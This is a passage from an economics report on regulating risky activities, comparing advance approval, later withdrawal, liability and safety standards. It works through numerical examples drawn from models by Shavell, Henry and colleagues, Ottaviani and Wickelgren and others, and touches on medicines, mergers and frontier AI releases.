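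Better evidence can reduce both errors at once. Suppose an improved test allowed only 5 wrong approvals and 60 wrong refusals. With a harm of 10, the total loss would fall from 270 to 110. The test would be worth using if the expense of testing all 1,000 proposals, plus the benefits people lose while they wait for the results, came to less than 160. Those lost benefits can be considerable for something like a new medicine.

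### Permission and general standards

Most arguments for acting early support a general requirement but do not show that an official should approve each action. A training rule would have dealt with the clinic that could not pay, and a sprinkler rule deals with the hotel owners who underestimate fires. Logue also mentions licences, which give permission to a person or business rather than for each action. For example, an authority examines a surgeon's qualifications but does not approve every operation.

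Glaeser and Shleifer's argument may count against case-by-case permission. Their rules are easy to enforce because violations bring small fines and an inspector can check for safety equipment or a warning label with little effort. A permit for a valuable project is worth much more to the applicant, and the reviewer must use judgment in granting it, so the applicant has a strong reason to seek influence. They also report that countries with heavier regulation of new businesses tend to have more corruption and larger unofficial economies, without better social outcomes. This is only a correlation, and it may arise because corrupt governments create more permits. Discretion can also bring back the unpredictability that Schwartzstein and Shleifer hoped standards would remove.

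Case-by-case permission is easier to justify when proposals differ too much for a general rule, a single proposal could do serious harm, and a reviewer could learn something important by examining it. New medicines fit this description better than hotels do. A law on frontier AI models could set a standard by requiring every model to pass a named test before release, or it could require officials to approve each release. An authority that does not yet know which tests to require could start by reviewing models individually, then write a standard once it had seen enough of them.

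## The case for letting the action proceed and keeping the power to reverse it

Some evidence about an action appears only after people act, so a reviewer who decides in advance cannot use it. If a medicine harms one patient in 50,000, a trial of 3,000 people has about a 6 percent chance of including even one such case. Nobody knows for certain how a merger will affect prices until the companies have merged. Some economists therefore argue that an authority should often permit such actions early, watch what happens, and order them reversed if the evidence is unfavorable.

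A reviewer should accept more risk when the authority can withdraw a product before most of the harm occurs. The limit of about 9 percent on acceptable risk, for a harm ten times the benefit, assumed that the reviewer's decision was final. If the harm builds up evenly over ten years and the authority can recognise and withdraw a bad product after one, the possible harm is only as large as the benefit, and the limit rises to 50 percent. But if all the harm happens on the first day, withdrawal comes too late and the limit stays at about 9 percent.

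### Testing first and learning afterwards

Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, work out how long to test a product and when to withdraw it. In their model a product is either good or bad for society, and at first nobody knows which. Before introducing it, the company can run tests, which cost money and have public results. Once it is introduced, people learn more from using it, perhaps faster or slower than from the tests. This later evidence is free in itself, but a bad product harms society every day it stays on the market.

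Let *g* be the probability that the product is good, given the evidence so far. A planner who cared about society as a whole and controlled every decision would use three thresholds. During testing, the planner would abandon the product if *g* fell to *s\** and introduce it if *g* rose to *S\**. Once the product was on the market, the planner would withdraw it if *g* fell to *z\**. Henry and colleagues prove that *s\** ≤ *z\** ≤ *S\**.

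Suppose the thresholds are 20, 35 and 70 percent, and a new product starts at 50 percent. Good test results raise the figure to 70 percent, and the planner introduces the product. Complaints from users then lower the figure to 35 percent, and the planner withdraws the product. If early tests had instead lowered the figure to 30 percent, the planner would have kept testing, even though the planner would withdraw a product already on the market at that point. More tests cost only money, while more time on the market exposes the public to a product that is probably bad.

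The planner also keeps a product on the market for a while after its expected value turns negative. Suppose a good product is worth 10 a month to society and a bad one does 10 a month of harm. If the product has a 45 percent chance of being good, the expected result is a loss of 1 a month. But withdrawal is final in this model, so it would end any chance of learning that the product is good. A small expected loss is worth accepting for a time to keep that chance.

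### Liability, withdrawal and authorisation compared

Companies would not make the same choices as this planner. Suppose the company earns 4 a month whether its product is good or bad. Other people gain 6 a month from a good product and lose 14 a month from a bad one, so society as a whole gains 10 or loses 10. Without regulation, the company would skip the tests, introduce the product at once and never withdraw it.

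The gain of 6 to other people is what economists call a positive externality, a benefit the company cannot charge for. A vaccine, for example, also protects people who never bought it.

Henry and colleagues compare three ways to influence the company. The first is strict liability, under which the company pays a sum for every month a bad product is on the market. The table shows what the company and society get each month, and the chance of a good product needed to break even that month.

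| | Good product | Bad product | Break-even *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 10 | −10 | 50% |
| Company, no liability | 4 | 4 | 0% |
| Company, pays 14 | 4 | −10 | 71% |
| Company, pays 8 | 4 | −4 | 50% |

Paying 14 compensates other people in full, but it makes the company too cautious. The company bears society's whole loss from a bad product but receives less than half of society's gain from a good one. It therefore gives up on tests too early, introduces good products too late and withdraws them too soon. If the company could collect the full 10 from a good product, full liability would lead to the best result at every stage.

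A payment of 8 makes the company withdraw at the right time, because its gains and losses are both 40 percent of society's. But the company still pays the full cost of testing, and extra evidence is worth less to it than to society. It therefore abandons some products that deserve more tests and introduces others too early. The best payment is between 4 and 14. It should be below 8 if the product looks unpromising at the start, to encourage testing, and above 8 if it looks promising, to discourage a hasty introduction.

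The second method is withdrawal alone. The company introduces the product whenever it likes, and an authority orders it off the market once *g* falls to a set level. Nobody requires the company to test, but it does better to collect stronger evidence first, because a product introduced right at the withdrawal level would have to come off the market immediately. The company also keeps its 4 a month until the order comes, so it tests for longer than it would under a liability rule that led to withdrawal at the same point. But it may introduce the product sooner than under liability, because each month of delay costs it more. Henry and colleagues show that this happens when tests are cheap.

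Under the third method, authorisation, the authority must approve the product before it is introduced and can order its withdrawal later. The company still decides when to give up testing, because the authority cannot force it to continue.

### Why remove liability?

Under authorisation, the authority directly controls introduction and withdrawal, so liability is useful only for influencing how long the company tests. Whether it helps therefore depends on whether the company would otherwise test too much or too little.

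If other people gain little from a good product, the company tests too much. It collects nearly all of a good product's benefit and bears none of a bad product's harm, so it keeps trying to get a poor product approved. Liability discourages this, and the authority can set the thresholds for approval and withdrawal at the levels a social planner would choose. If other people gain a great deal, the company gives up too soon, and liability would make it give up even sooner. Henry and colleagues conclude that in that case approval should remove the company's liability, which is the form of preemption that Sacks opposed.

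Even without liability, a company whose product mostly benefits others may not test enough. The authority can encourage more testing by approving on somewhat weaker evidence, and withdrawing approval somewhat later, than the planner would. When Henry and colleagues say that authorisation should be lenient, they mean lenient relative to the planner's thresholds, so a lenient authority might still demand years of trials.

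They argue that actual regulation roughly fits these results. Most ordinary products need little approval and their makers face liability, while medicines need long trials and their makers are rarely liable in practice. Aircraft fall in between. The US Federal Aviation Administration lets manufacturers certify many parts of their own aircraft, and an official audit in 2015 found that one manufacturer had approved about 90 percent of its own design decisions. The Boeing 737 MAX received certification 394 days after its first flight.

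This is weak evidence that leniency is the right policy. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed soon afterwards, in Indonesia and Ethiopia, and the US government grounded the model. An agency under the industry's influence would also be lenient, and Henry and colleagues acknowledge that industries can easily capture specialised regulators. Their ranking of products by benefits to others is also a judgement, not a measurement, and American law does not follow this ranking consistently. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that federal approval protected the maker of a medical device from lawsuits under state law, but in 2009 it refused the same protection to the maker of a drug.

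The argument for removing liability also leaves out compensation. In this model, payments matter only because they affect what the company does, so a patient's uninsured injury gets no extra weight. Paying for tests is also a more direct way to get more of them. Henry and colleagues accept that a regulator who could subsidise tests without limit would not need to be lenient, though the regulator would have to raise the money and judge which projects deserved it.

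### When undoing the action is expensive

Withdrawal costs nothing in that model, but in practice a company may have to close a factory or separate two merged businesses. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023) focus on this cost in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*.

Their model has two periods. At the start, a regulator blocks or permits an activity whose value to society is uncertain. If the activity goes ahead, everyone learns its true value, *v*, during the first period. The regulator can then order the company to undo it, at a cost *k*, or let it continue through a second period that counts *n* times as much as the first. Undoing the activity is worthwhile only if the future loss exceeds the cost, so *v* must be below −*k/n*. An activity that does slightly more harm than good should therefore stay, even though the regulator would have blocked it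 had it known *v* at the start.

Suppose an activity has a 40 percent chance of gaining 10 per period and a 60 percent chance of losing 10, and that the second period counts five times as much as the first. The expected loss is 2 in the first period and 12 overall, so a regulator who could never undo the activity should block it. A regulator who can undo it after the first period, at a cost of *k*, expects to lose 2 in the first period, gain 20 from the 40 percent chance of a good second period, and spend 0.6*k* on reversal. The expected total is 18 − 0.6*k*, so permitting the activity is better than blocking it whenever *k* is below 30, even though the activity will probably turn out to be harmful.

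More uncertainty strengthens the case for permission, contrary to the common intuition that it is a reason to wait. Suppose the good outcome were worth 25 per period and the bad one cost 20, so that the average was still a loss of 2. The regulator should now permit the activity if undoing it costs less than 80. The wider gap between outcomes favors permission because the regulator can let a good outcome continue for the whole second period and cut a bad one short.

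But the intuition is correct if the damage comes early. In the first example, the bad outcome causes a loss of 60 over both periods. If all 60 came in the first period, permitting the activity would lose 12 on average, however little it cost to undo. The regulator also has to notice the bad outcome before it can reverse the decision, and in this model everyone notices automatically.

### When to promise not to reopen the decision

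A company that knows the regulator may change its mind might not go ahead. Ottaviani and Wickelgren show that it can then be best for the regulator to promise in advance never to reopen the decision. This is true only if the activity is worthwhile on average and the company gains much less from it than society does when it turns out well enough to continue.

Their numerical example, with figures multiplied by 100 here, has an activity whose value to society is equally likely to be anything from −50 to 100 per period. Undoing it costs the company 50, and the second period counts twice as much as the first. The company's profit per period is 10 minus a quarter of the value to society (they allow a range of figures around 10), so the company earns most when the activity harms society most. A regulator who reviews the activity afterwards will undo it if the value is below −25, which happens one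 time in six.

The company expects to earn 3.75 in the first period. If the regulator lets it continue, it earns almost nothing on average in the second, because the regulator has stopped the most profitable cases and the company loses money in many of the others. The second period therefore adds only about 1 to its expected earnings, while the expected cost of having to undo the activity is about 8.3. The company expects to lose money overall, so it stays out. The table compares this outcome with two promises the regulator could make.

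| Regulator's policy | Company's expected profit | Expected value to society |
|---|---|---|
| Undo whenever it is worthwhile afterwards (below −25) | −3.5, so it stays out | 0 |
| Undo only below about −31 | 0, so it just breaks even | 79 |
| Never undo | 11 | 75 |

If a regulator promises never to reopen a case, society has to live with some harmful outcomes, but this is much better than losing the activity. A promise to act only in the worst cases is slightly better still. However, a company might believe only the first promise, because outsiders can easily see whether a regulator has reopened a case but cannot easily tell which standard it applied. If the money were available, the regulator could avoid the need for either promise by agreeing to compensate the company if it had to undo the activity.

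If the company's profits rise with the activity's value to society, a promise is much less likely to be useful. In that case, later review can even improve the company's behaviour if only the company knows how good the activity has turned out to be. For example, a company that has cut its costs by merging might keep its prices low to convince the regulator that the merger was a success, which also benefits its customers.

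### Mergers as an example

Mergers show both sides of the argument. In 2014 the European Commission approved Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp partly because it thought the two services would be technically hard to combine. Facebook later combined them to a significant extent, and the Commission fined it for supplying inaccurate information. The US Federal Trade Commission also let the purchase go ahead, but sued Facebook for anti-competitive behaviour six years later.

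Whether a regulator should promise to leave a merger alone depends on what it is uncertain about. If it doesn't know how much money the merger will save, the company and society want the same outcome, because larger savings are good for both. Ottaviani and Wickelgren show that their interests conflict if the regulator doesn't know how closely the two companies' products compete. If customers see the products as near substitutes, a merger removes a lot of competition, so profits rise and society loses. The regulator would then break up the most profitable mergers, so companies might not propose mergers that were worthwhile on average. A promise is more useful in this case, provided that the benefits of the good mergers go mostly to customers.

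This is a theoretical result, and it doesn't show that fear of a later review has stopped any actual merger. It also assumes that the regulator gives company profits the same weight as everything else, while most competition authorities consider only the effect on consumers.

A company can also make its own activity harder to undo. Ottaviani and Wickelgren suggest that Facebook's work to join its platform with WhatsApp's has this effect, since a breakup becomes more expensive as the systems are combined. They prove that a company choosing the cost of reversal will set it higher than is best for society. A regulator who relies on withdrawal should therefore consider this cost from the start, and may do better to block an activity that the company could quickly make permanent. But the cost is not always as high as companies suggest. Kwoka and Valletti, whose work Ottaviani and Wickelgren cite,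 describe past breakups that led to lower prices and more innovation.

### Who looks for the harm?

Permitting an action in order to learn from it works only if somebody looks for the harm. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus argue in *Regulation and responsible innovation* that a regulator who investigates harm well can leave the company with no reason to investigate it. They consider a company that divides a fixed amount of money and staff between developing a product and investigating whether it is harmful, so more investigation lowers the chance of finishing the product. They give the example of OpenAI, which promised 20 percent of its computing power to a team working on long-term risks, did not deliver it and later disbanded the team.

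The regulator in this model cannot investigate a product until it is on the market. It can then study the product within a fixed budget, fine the company if there is proof of harm, and perhaps ban the product without proof. It cares about consumers but not the company's profit, so it tends to be too cautious. Figueroa and colleagues find that a legislature can correct this with the right combination of fines, budgets and powers to ban. But every combination that leads the regulator to make the best decisions also removes the company's reason to investigate.

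They prove this separately for products that should stay on the market while the harm is unknown and for products that should not. Suppose consumers gain 10 from a product and the company earns 10, so the product is worth having if its harm is below 20. If the harm is equally likely to be 5 or 25, the average is 15 and the product should stay on the market until somebody proves that the harm is 25. A company that investigates and finds a harm of 25 will lose the product. If it finds a harm of 5, it keeps at most the 10 it would have earned anyway, so it is better off not investigating.

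Now suppose the harm is equally likely to be 5 or 65. The average is 35, so the regulator should ban the product unless somebody shows that the harm is only 5. The company seems to have a good reason to investigate, since evidence could save its product, but the regulator needs a reason too. If it finds that the harm is 5, consumers gain 5 and society gains 15, because society also counts the company's profit. A regulator who considers only consumers will therefore investigate too little. A legislature can correct this with a fine of 10, paid to consumers even when the product is safe enough to stay. The fine can also represent a permit fee or required spending on reducing harm. But it takes all the company's profit even if the product is saved, so the company has no reason to investigate.

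The second case is less convincing than the first because the company expects to earn nothing no matter what it does, so it has no reason to develop the product either. A fine slightly below its profit would give it some reason to do both, but the regulator would then investigate slightly too little.

Figueroa and colleagues also consider partial remedies. If the expected harm is larger than the consumers' gain, the legislature can let the regulator ban products without proof, while keeping fines below the company's profit and limiting the regulator's budget. In the example with harms of 5 and 25, the regulator would then ban the product by default, because the expected harm of 15 is more than the consumers' gain of 10. The company would investigate to try to show that the harm was only 5. If nobody found any evidence, society would lose a product that was worth having on average. If the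 expected harm is smaller than the consumers' gain, no combination of these tools gives the company a reason to investigate.

In their numerical examples, the product is worth 2 to society, of which 1 goes to consumers. Encouraging the company to investigate justifies the worse regulatory decisions when the expected harm is 1.65 or more, but not when it is 1.49 or less. These figures depend on an assumed distribution of harm, so a legislature cannot use them to find the threshold for a real product.

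Several assumptions make the conflict sharper than it may be in practice. One is that no harm occurs while the regulator investigates, which leaves out the main danger of permitting first. Others are that the company cannot hide what it finds and cannot easily change the product after discovering a problem. If it could repair the product cheaply, early evidence would be more valuable to it.

The most important assumption is that the regulator can do nothing before release. A regulator that could require specified tests and see the results before the product went on sale would not have to rely on the company's willingness to investigate. Figueroa and colleagues do not recommend leaving all the work to the company, since that would give up what the regulator can learn later. But their result is a reason to require some evidence beforehand, even when the product will be easy to withdraw.

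## The case for combining requirements set in advance with liability

Many risky activities are subject to both kinds of control. An American drug company must test a new medicine before the Food and Drug Administration licenses it, and patients can often still sue if the medicine harms them. Federal rules govern how companies handle hazardous waste, and another federal law makes them pay for the harm it causes. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, point out that economists nevertheless tended to treat the two methods as substitutes and to recommend whichever cost less to administer.

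Shavell's four factors suggest that liability and regulation fail for different reasons, so each might make up for the other's weakness. His 1983 model, published as *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), shows how to set a safety standard for firms that victims can also sue.

### Why the standard should be lower

A regulator who cannot tell firms apart and relies on a standard alone should choose the care that suits the average harm, *E(h)*. At that level, *s*, another dollar of care by every firm reduces expected harm by a dollar on average:

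−*p′(s)* · *E(h)* = 1

When both methods apply, a firm takes whichever is greater, the care that the standard requires or the care that liability makes worthwhile. Liability prompts more care from firms that threaten more harm, so the most dangerous ones may already do more than the standard requires. The standard then changes only what the less dangerous ones do. The regulator should therefore set it with those firms in mind. If *H(s)* is the average harm among the firms that the standard forces to take more care, the condition becomes

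−*p′(s)* · *H(s)* = 1

*H(s)* is smaller than *E(h)*, so the best standard is lower than it would be without liability. A regulator without liability has to keep the standard high because lowering it would reduce care at the most dangerous sites. Liability keeps care high at those sites, so the regulator can demand less of firms that pose little risk.

An invented example, not Shavell's, shows the size of the effect. Two firms have the same chance of an accident, *p(x)* = 0.1*e*^(−*x*), where *x* is the level of care, so the chance is 10 percent without any care. An accident does harm *h* of 30 at the smaller firm and 90 at the larger one, with all amounts in millions of dollars. Both firms can pay in full, but the chance of being held liable, *q*, is only 0.6. The ideal level of care is ln(0.1*h*), but under liability alone each firm expects to pay only 0.6*h* for an accident, so it chooses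 ln(0.06*h*).

| Method | Care, smaller firm | Care, larger firm | Total cost of care and expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | 0.59 | 1.69 | 5.61 |
| Standard alone (1.79) | 1.79 | 1.79 | 5.58 |
| Both (standard 1.10) | 1.10 | 1.69 | 5.45 |
| Ideal | 1.10 | 2.20 | 5.30 |

A standard of 1.79 suits a firm whose accidents do 60 of harm. The smaller firm's accidents do less harm than that and the larger firm's do more, so the smaller firm spends 0.69 too much on care and the larger one 0.41 too little. If firms are also liable, the regulator can lower the standard to 1.10, which is right for the smaller firm. The larger firm still spends 1.69, because it expects to pay for most of its accidents. Its slightly lower care costs society 0.06, but the smaller firm's lower spending saves 0.19.

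Combining the two is not always better. If *q* falls to 0.5, the larger firm spends only 1.50 under liability, and the combination costs 5.60, slightly more than the 5.58 for the standard alone. The regulator should then go back to a standard of 1.79, and the threat of a lawsuit no longer affects either firm. Shavell proves that the standard alone is best whenever *q* or the ability to pay, *w*, is low enough. If victims always sue and every firm can pay in full, liability alone is best.

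In his own example, a firm's accident would do between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. If the regulator uses only a standard, the best one requires $86.12 of care. With liability added, if each firm has assets of $80,000 and a 90 percent chance of being sued, the best standard falls to $70 and affects only the few firms that would do less than about $13,000 of harm. With assets of $70,000 and a 65 percent chance of suit, the best standard is $76 and affects firms that would do less than about $31,000 of harm. With assets of $60,000 and a 50 percent chance, it returns to $86.12 and affects every firm.

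### When the regulator knows something that firms do not

In the basic model, firms know everything about their own risks. In an extension, Shavell adds a component of harm that only the regulator knows, such as the toxicity of a chemical that all the firms use. This component may be $0, $10,000 or $20,000, and firms act on its expected value. If a firm's assets are $80,000 and the chance of suit is 90 percent, the best standard alongside liability is $70 when the hidden component is $10,000 and $81 when it is $20,000. When the component is zero, the regulator should set no standard, because firms overestimate the danger and take more than enough care.

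The standard therefore makes up for both the firms' mistake about the risk and the weakness of liability. Shavell assumes that the regulator cannot simply tell firms about the danger, because some information about risk is too complex or technical to pass on easily.

He also leaves out the cost of running the two systems. In the invented example, adding liability to the standard saves 0.13, and adding a standard to liability saves 0.16. Combining them is worthwhile only if the added system costs less to run than it saves. In Shavell's example, the chance of an accident is about 3 in 10,000. If dealing with each accident cost $200, the liability system would cost well under a dollar per firm. Inspecting every firm, rather than a sample, would almost certainly cost more.

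### Larger damages and differences in wealth

Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, objects that the advantage of combining regulation with liability depends on courts repeating the same error. A court that knew the chance of being held liable was 0.6 could divide the harm by 0.6 to set each award, giving 50 for a harm of 30 and 150 for a harm of 90. Each firm would then expect to pay the true harm, and liability alone would reach the ideal total of 5.30.

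Larger awards don't help when firms cannot pay them, but Schmitz shows that combining the two methods still has no advantage over the better method alone if every firm has the same wealth. Under the larger awards, firms with *h* up to *qw* take ideal care, and firms with a larger *h* all take the care that would suit a harm of *qw*. A standard below that level affects only firms already taking ideal care and makes them spend too much. A standard above it binds every firm, so liability has no effect.

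This objection is strong in theory, but it requires courts to estimate *q* for a particular hazard. That may be hard, because judges see the cases that victims bring and have little direct evidence about the ones they don't. If the estimate is too low, awards will be too large and firms will take too much care.

Schmitz gives a different reason for joint use, which is that some firms are rich and others are poor. This reason holds even if victims always sue. Suppose they do, and there are four firms. One rich firm and one poor firm have accidents that do 30 of harm, and another rich firm and another poor firm have accidents that do 90. The rich firms can pay for all the harm, but the poor ones can pay only 10, which is so little that liability gives them no reason to take any care.

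| Method | Total cost, four firms |
|---|---|
| Liability alone | 17.30 |
| Standard alone (1.79) | 11.17 |
| Both (standard 1.61) | 11.03 |
| Standard of 1.79 for poor firms, liability for rich firms | 10.88 |

The combination is better than the standard alone because the larger rich firm voluntarily spends 2.20. The standard binds the other three firms, whose average harm is 50 rather than 60, so the best standard is again lower than it would be without liability. Schmitz proves that the result holds in general when one group of firms is too poor for liability to work well, the other is rich enough, and there are enough poor firms for a standard alone to be better than liability alone.

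This argument depends on the regulator setting one standard for all firms. As the last row of the table shows, a regulator who could set a separate standard for poor firms would do better still, and no firm would need both kinds of control. Schmitz recognises this and suggests that exempting the rich from a safety rule might violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Compulsory insurance would also reduce the difference between rich and poor firms.

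### When firms cannot tell what a court will require

Kolstad and colleagues model a negligence rule and assume that victims always sue and firms can always pay, but that a firm doesn't know how much care the court will demand. This uncertainty is greatest for new technologies. Their example is genetic engineering, where courts would have had few earlier cases to guide them.

Let *R(x)* be the probability that the court will require more care than *x*. The firm then chooses *x* to minimise

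*x + p(x)h · R(x)*

An extra unit of care benefits the firm in two ways. It reduces the expected harm, but the firm counts only part of that reduction because it may not have to pay for the harm. It also makes a finding of negligence less likely, which is worth nothing to society because it only moves the loss from the firm to the victim. Firms therefore take too little care if the part of the harm reduction they ignore is larger than their gain from the lower chance of being found negligent, and too much if it is smaller.

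For the firm whose accidents do 90 of harm, ideal care is 2.20, which leaves an expected harm of 1. If the firm thinks the court's standard is equally likely to fall anywhere within 0.5 of the ideal, spending 2.20 leaves it with a 50 percent chance of being held liable for an accident. Spending another 0.01 on care reduces expected harm by 0.01, which saves the firm 0.005 because it expects to pay for only half the harm. It also lowers the chance of liability by 1 percentage point, which saves another 0.01. The firm saves 0.015 by spending 0.01, so it keeps adding care until it has spent about 2.43.

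If the court's standard could fall anywhere within 2 of the ideal, an extra 0.01 of care lowers the chance of liability by only a quarter of a percentage point. The firm gains 0.0075, less than the extra care costs, so it spends only about 1.98 on care. Kolstad and colleagues prove more generally that firms take too much care when the legal standard is slightly uncertain and too little when it is very uncertain. Firms also take too little care if extra care is very expensive at the ideal level, or if they believe that courts will require far less than the ideal.

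A safety standard changes these beliefs. Kolstad and colleagues assume that a firm expects no court to accept less care than the regulator requires. With the most lenient verdicts ruled out, the firm considers liability more likely at any given level of care, so it becomes more careful. This helps when firms would otherwise take too little care, but makes the problem worse when they would otherwise take too much.

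The best standard is again below the ideal level of care. In the second case, a standard of about 1.20 leads the firm to spend 2.20, because it fears the court will require more than the regulator did. If the regulator required 2.20, the firm would spend about 2.50. These results depend on firms treating the standard as a minimum. A firm that took a low standard as a sign of what courts would accept might take less care.

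In a short comment also called *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) point out a gap in the original proof. The formula multiplies average expected harm by the chance of liability, as if the two were unrelated. But in the model, a court decides how much care was necessary after learning about the accident, so it may demand more care when the danger turns out to have been greater. The firm would then be liable mostly in the worse cases, and its average payment when liable would be higher than the formula assumes.

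Ewerhart and Schmitz repair the proof by adding two premises. The court must base damages on the harm that people could have expected beforehand instead of the victim's actual loss, and the chance of an accident must not depend on the facts that shape the court's view. They call these premises mild, but the first departs from practice, because courts commonly try to compensate victims for what they actually lost.

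Schmitz makes the more damaging criticism that the regulator in Kolstad and colleagues' model knows the ideal level of care, so it could simply require that level and do without liability. They therefore explain how a regulator should set a standard when firms are already liable for negligence, but not why a legislature should want liability at all. Shavell's model does explain this, because its regulator cannot tell firms apart and liability makes the more dangerous ones take more care.

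*The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* (2019) gives another reason to combine the two, which applies when victims can limit their own exposure to a risk but money can only partly compensate them, as with death or serious injury. Negligence liability alone then works poorly, and adding a safety standard can let courts apply a higher and more efficient standard of negligence. The regulator's requirement should again be lower than the court's. This fits the legal doctrines that breaking a safety rule is enough to make a firm negligent and that obeying the rule does not protect it from a finding of negligence.

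### When courts hold the wrong firms liable

In Shavell's model, liability may be too weak to affect a firm's behaviour, but lawsuits never do harm. Schwartzstein and Shleifer instead consider courts that sometimes hold safe firms liable, so the threat of litigation deters useful activities.

In the model, each firm has either a safe or an unsafe design, as with nuclear power plants. An extra precaution makes an unsafe design less dangerous but does nothing for a safe one. Suppose an accident does 100 of harm, the precaution costs 4, and the chances of an accident are as follows.

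| | Safe design | Unsafe design |
|---|---|---|
| Without the precaution | 8% | 10% |
| With the precaution | 8% | 2% |

Only firms with unsafe designs should take the precaution, which costs 4 and reduces the expected harm from those designs by 8. After an accident, the court can see whether the firm took the precaution, but it can be wrong about whether the firm needed it. Suppose it mistakes 20 percent of unsafe designs for safe ones and 25 percent of safe designs for unsafe ones. Damages then have to be at least 50 to make firms with unsafe designs take the precaution. Such a firm has a 10 percent chance of an accident if it skips the precaution, and an 80 percent chance of being held liable if one happens, so damages of 50 give it an expected payment of 4, which equals the cost of the precaution.

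A firm with a safe design skips the precaution and expects to pay 8 percent of 25 percent of 50, which is 1. This matters because firms often collect only part of the benefit of what they do, and Schwartzstein and Shleifer assume that the government cannot subsidise them. If the activity is worth 12 to society but a firm collects only 0.5, the firm will stay out because it expects to pay 1. Society then loses 4, the benefit of 12 minus the expected harm of 8.

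Strict liability is worse in this setting. It also takes damages of 50 to make firms with unsafe designs take the precaution, but safe firms would then expect to pay 4 instead of 1, and unsafe ones would expect to pay 1 even after taking the precaution. If firms collected the whole benefit, strict liability would lead to the best result without needing a regulator.

A regulator can help by examining each design before the firm decides whether to build. The law can then reduce damages for firms the regulator clears, while keeping them at 50 for the rest. Regulators make mistakes, so they clear some unsafe designs, and the owners of those designs skip the precaution.

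How far to reduce the damages depends on whether an unsafe plant without the precaution is better than no plant. If the activity is worth 12, the plant is better than none, because the expected harm is only 10, and clearance should remove liability altogether. If the activity is worth only 9, society loses 1 on each such plant, so cleared firms should still pay something. Suppose every firm collects at least 0.5. Damages of 25 then cost a safe firm 0.5 on average and drive none away. An unsafe firm cleared by mistake expects to pay 2, which is too little to make it take the precaution but enough to keep out unsafe firms that would collect less than 2. Society avoids a loss of 1 for each firm that stays out.

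The regulator also has to be accurate. If the activity is worth 12 and the amounts that firms collect are spread evenly from 0.5 to 12, removing liability for cleared firms is an improvement only if at least 93 percent of them are actually safe. The threshold is this high because court errors deter few safe firms in this example, while every mistaken clearance lets an unsafe firm skip a worthwhile precaution. Larger court errors would make immunity easier to justify.

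Schwartzstein and Shleifer acknowledge that a firm cleared in advance knows it can skip the precaution. If the same information came out only at trial, firms with unsafe designs could not be sure of escaping liability, and more of them would be careful. But damages would have to be higher to keep them careful, and this could deter more of the safe firms. Schwartzstein and Shleifer leave open which effect is usually larger.

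They suggest that the argument for removing liability may apply to vaccines and other medicines, which can be worth having even when the maker has not taken every proper precaution. They see no such argument for aircraft maintenance, because few people would want airlines to fly badly maintained planes. An airline that follows the rules should face lower damages but should not be immune from liability. Henry and colleagues also found a case for removing liability when people other than the company receive much of the benefit, although they studied how long a company keeps testing.

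### Why the models disagree about compliance

In Shavell's model, a firm that meets the standard should remain fully liable, because the regulator deliberately sets the standard too low for dangerous firms and relies on liability to make them do more. He notes that continued liability after compliance is the general legal principle. If compliance removed liability in the two-firm example, the larger firm would cut its spending from 1.69 to the required 1.10. Total cost would rise from 5.45 to 6.20, which is higher than under either method alone.

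Schwartzstein and Shleifer reach a different conclusion because they worry that firms will pay too much. In Shavell's model, firms pay too little because some victims never sue and some firms cannot pay, and every firm continues its activity whatever the cost. In Schwartzstein and Shleifer's model, victims always sue and firms can always pay, but courts sometimes penalise the wrong firms, and a firm that expects this can stop its activity. A legislature choosing between the two conclusions would want to know whether firms that comply with the requirements usually escape paying for harm they cause, or usually pay for harm they could not reasonably have prevented.

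Shavell's regulator sets one minimum standard for all firms, so compliance shows only that a firm has met that minimum. Schwartzstein and Shleifer's regulator instead examines each firm and judges whether it needs the precaution. Immunity is therefore easier to justify after an individual review than after compliance with a general standard, if the reviewer is rarely wrong.

Neither model covers a firm with both problems, such as a small vaccine developer that could not pay damages for a serious injury and receives little of its product's benefit. Removing liability would make such a firm only slightly less careful. But injured patients would lose whatever they could have recovered, and the review beforehand would have to catch almost every serious danger.

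## When the harm is larger than the responsible party can pay

A firm that could cause $1 billion of harm but is worth only $50 million has little reason to prevent most of that harm. Suppose a precaution costing $1 million would cut the chance of the accident from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. It would save society an average of $5 million, five times its cost. Under strict liability it would save the firm only half a percent of $50 million, or $250,000, so the firm does better to skip the precaution and risk bankruptcy.

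J. S. Summers analysed this problem in a 1983 article on "the disappearing defendant", using a model in which firms consider only average costs and nobody sells insurance. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) added insurance and the decision whether to carry on a risky activity. Economists have since used "disappearing defendant" and "judgment-proof" interchangeably. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, object that this confuses defendants who cannot pay with defendants whom nobody catches. The difference matters because larger awards can make up for poor detection but not for a defendant's lack of money.

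The firm's wealth matters less under negligence than under strict liability. The table shows how much, on average, the $1 million precaution saves firms of different sizes if a court would accept it as due care.

| Firm's wealth | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $0.25 million | $0.5 million |
| $150 million | $0.75 million | $1.5 million |
| $250 million | $1.25 million | $2.5 million |
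| $1 billion | $5 million | $10 million |

The precaution only halves the chance that the firm will have to pay under strict liability, but it removes that chance under negligence, because a careful firm owes nothing. The precaution is therefore worthwhile under strict liability only for a firm worth more than $200 million, while $100 million is enough under negligence. Shavell proves that firms generally begin to take proper care at a lower wealth under negligence. This counts against strict liability for poorly funded firms, provided the court can observe the precautions that matter.

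Neither rule does much to stop a poor firm from engaging in an activity that is too dangerous. Even with the precaution, the activity costs society $6 million ($1 million for care and $5 million in expected harm). A firm worth $50 million that skips the precaution expects to pay only $500,000, so it will go ahead with a project worth $600,000 to it, although the expected harm is $10 million. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of damage because it has only $100 million to lose.

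A safety standard can force the firm to take the precaution, but the firm still does not pay for most of the harm that remains. Strict liability would add an expected $250,000 to the $1 million cost of care, so the firm would go ahead with any project worth more than $1.25 million. A reviewer who examined the project itself could refuse it if it was worth less than $6 million. A tax or insurance premium of $5 million would have the same effect without a reviewer, if someone could calculate the right amount.

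### Character.AI's bankruptcy

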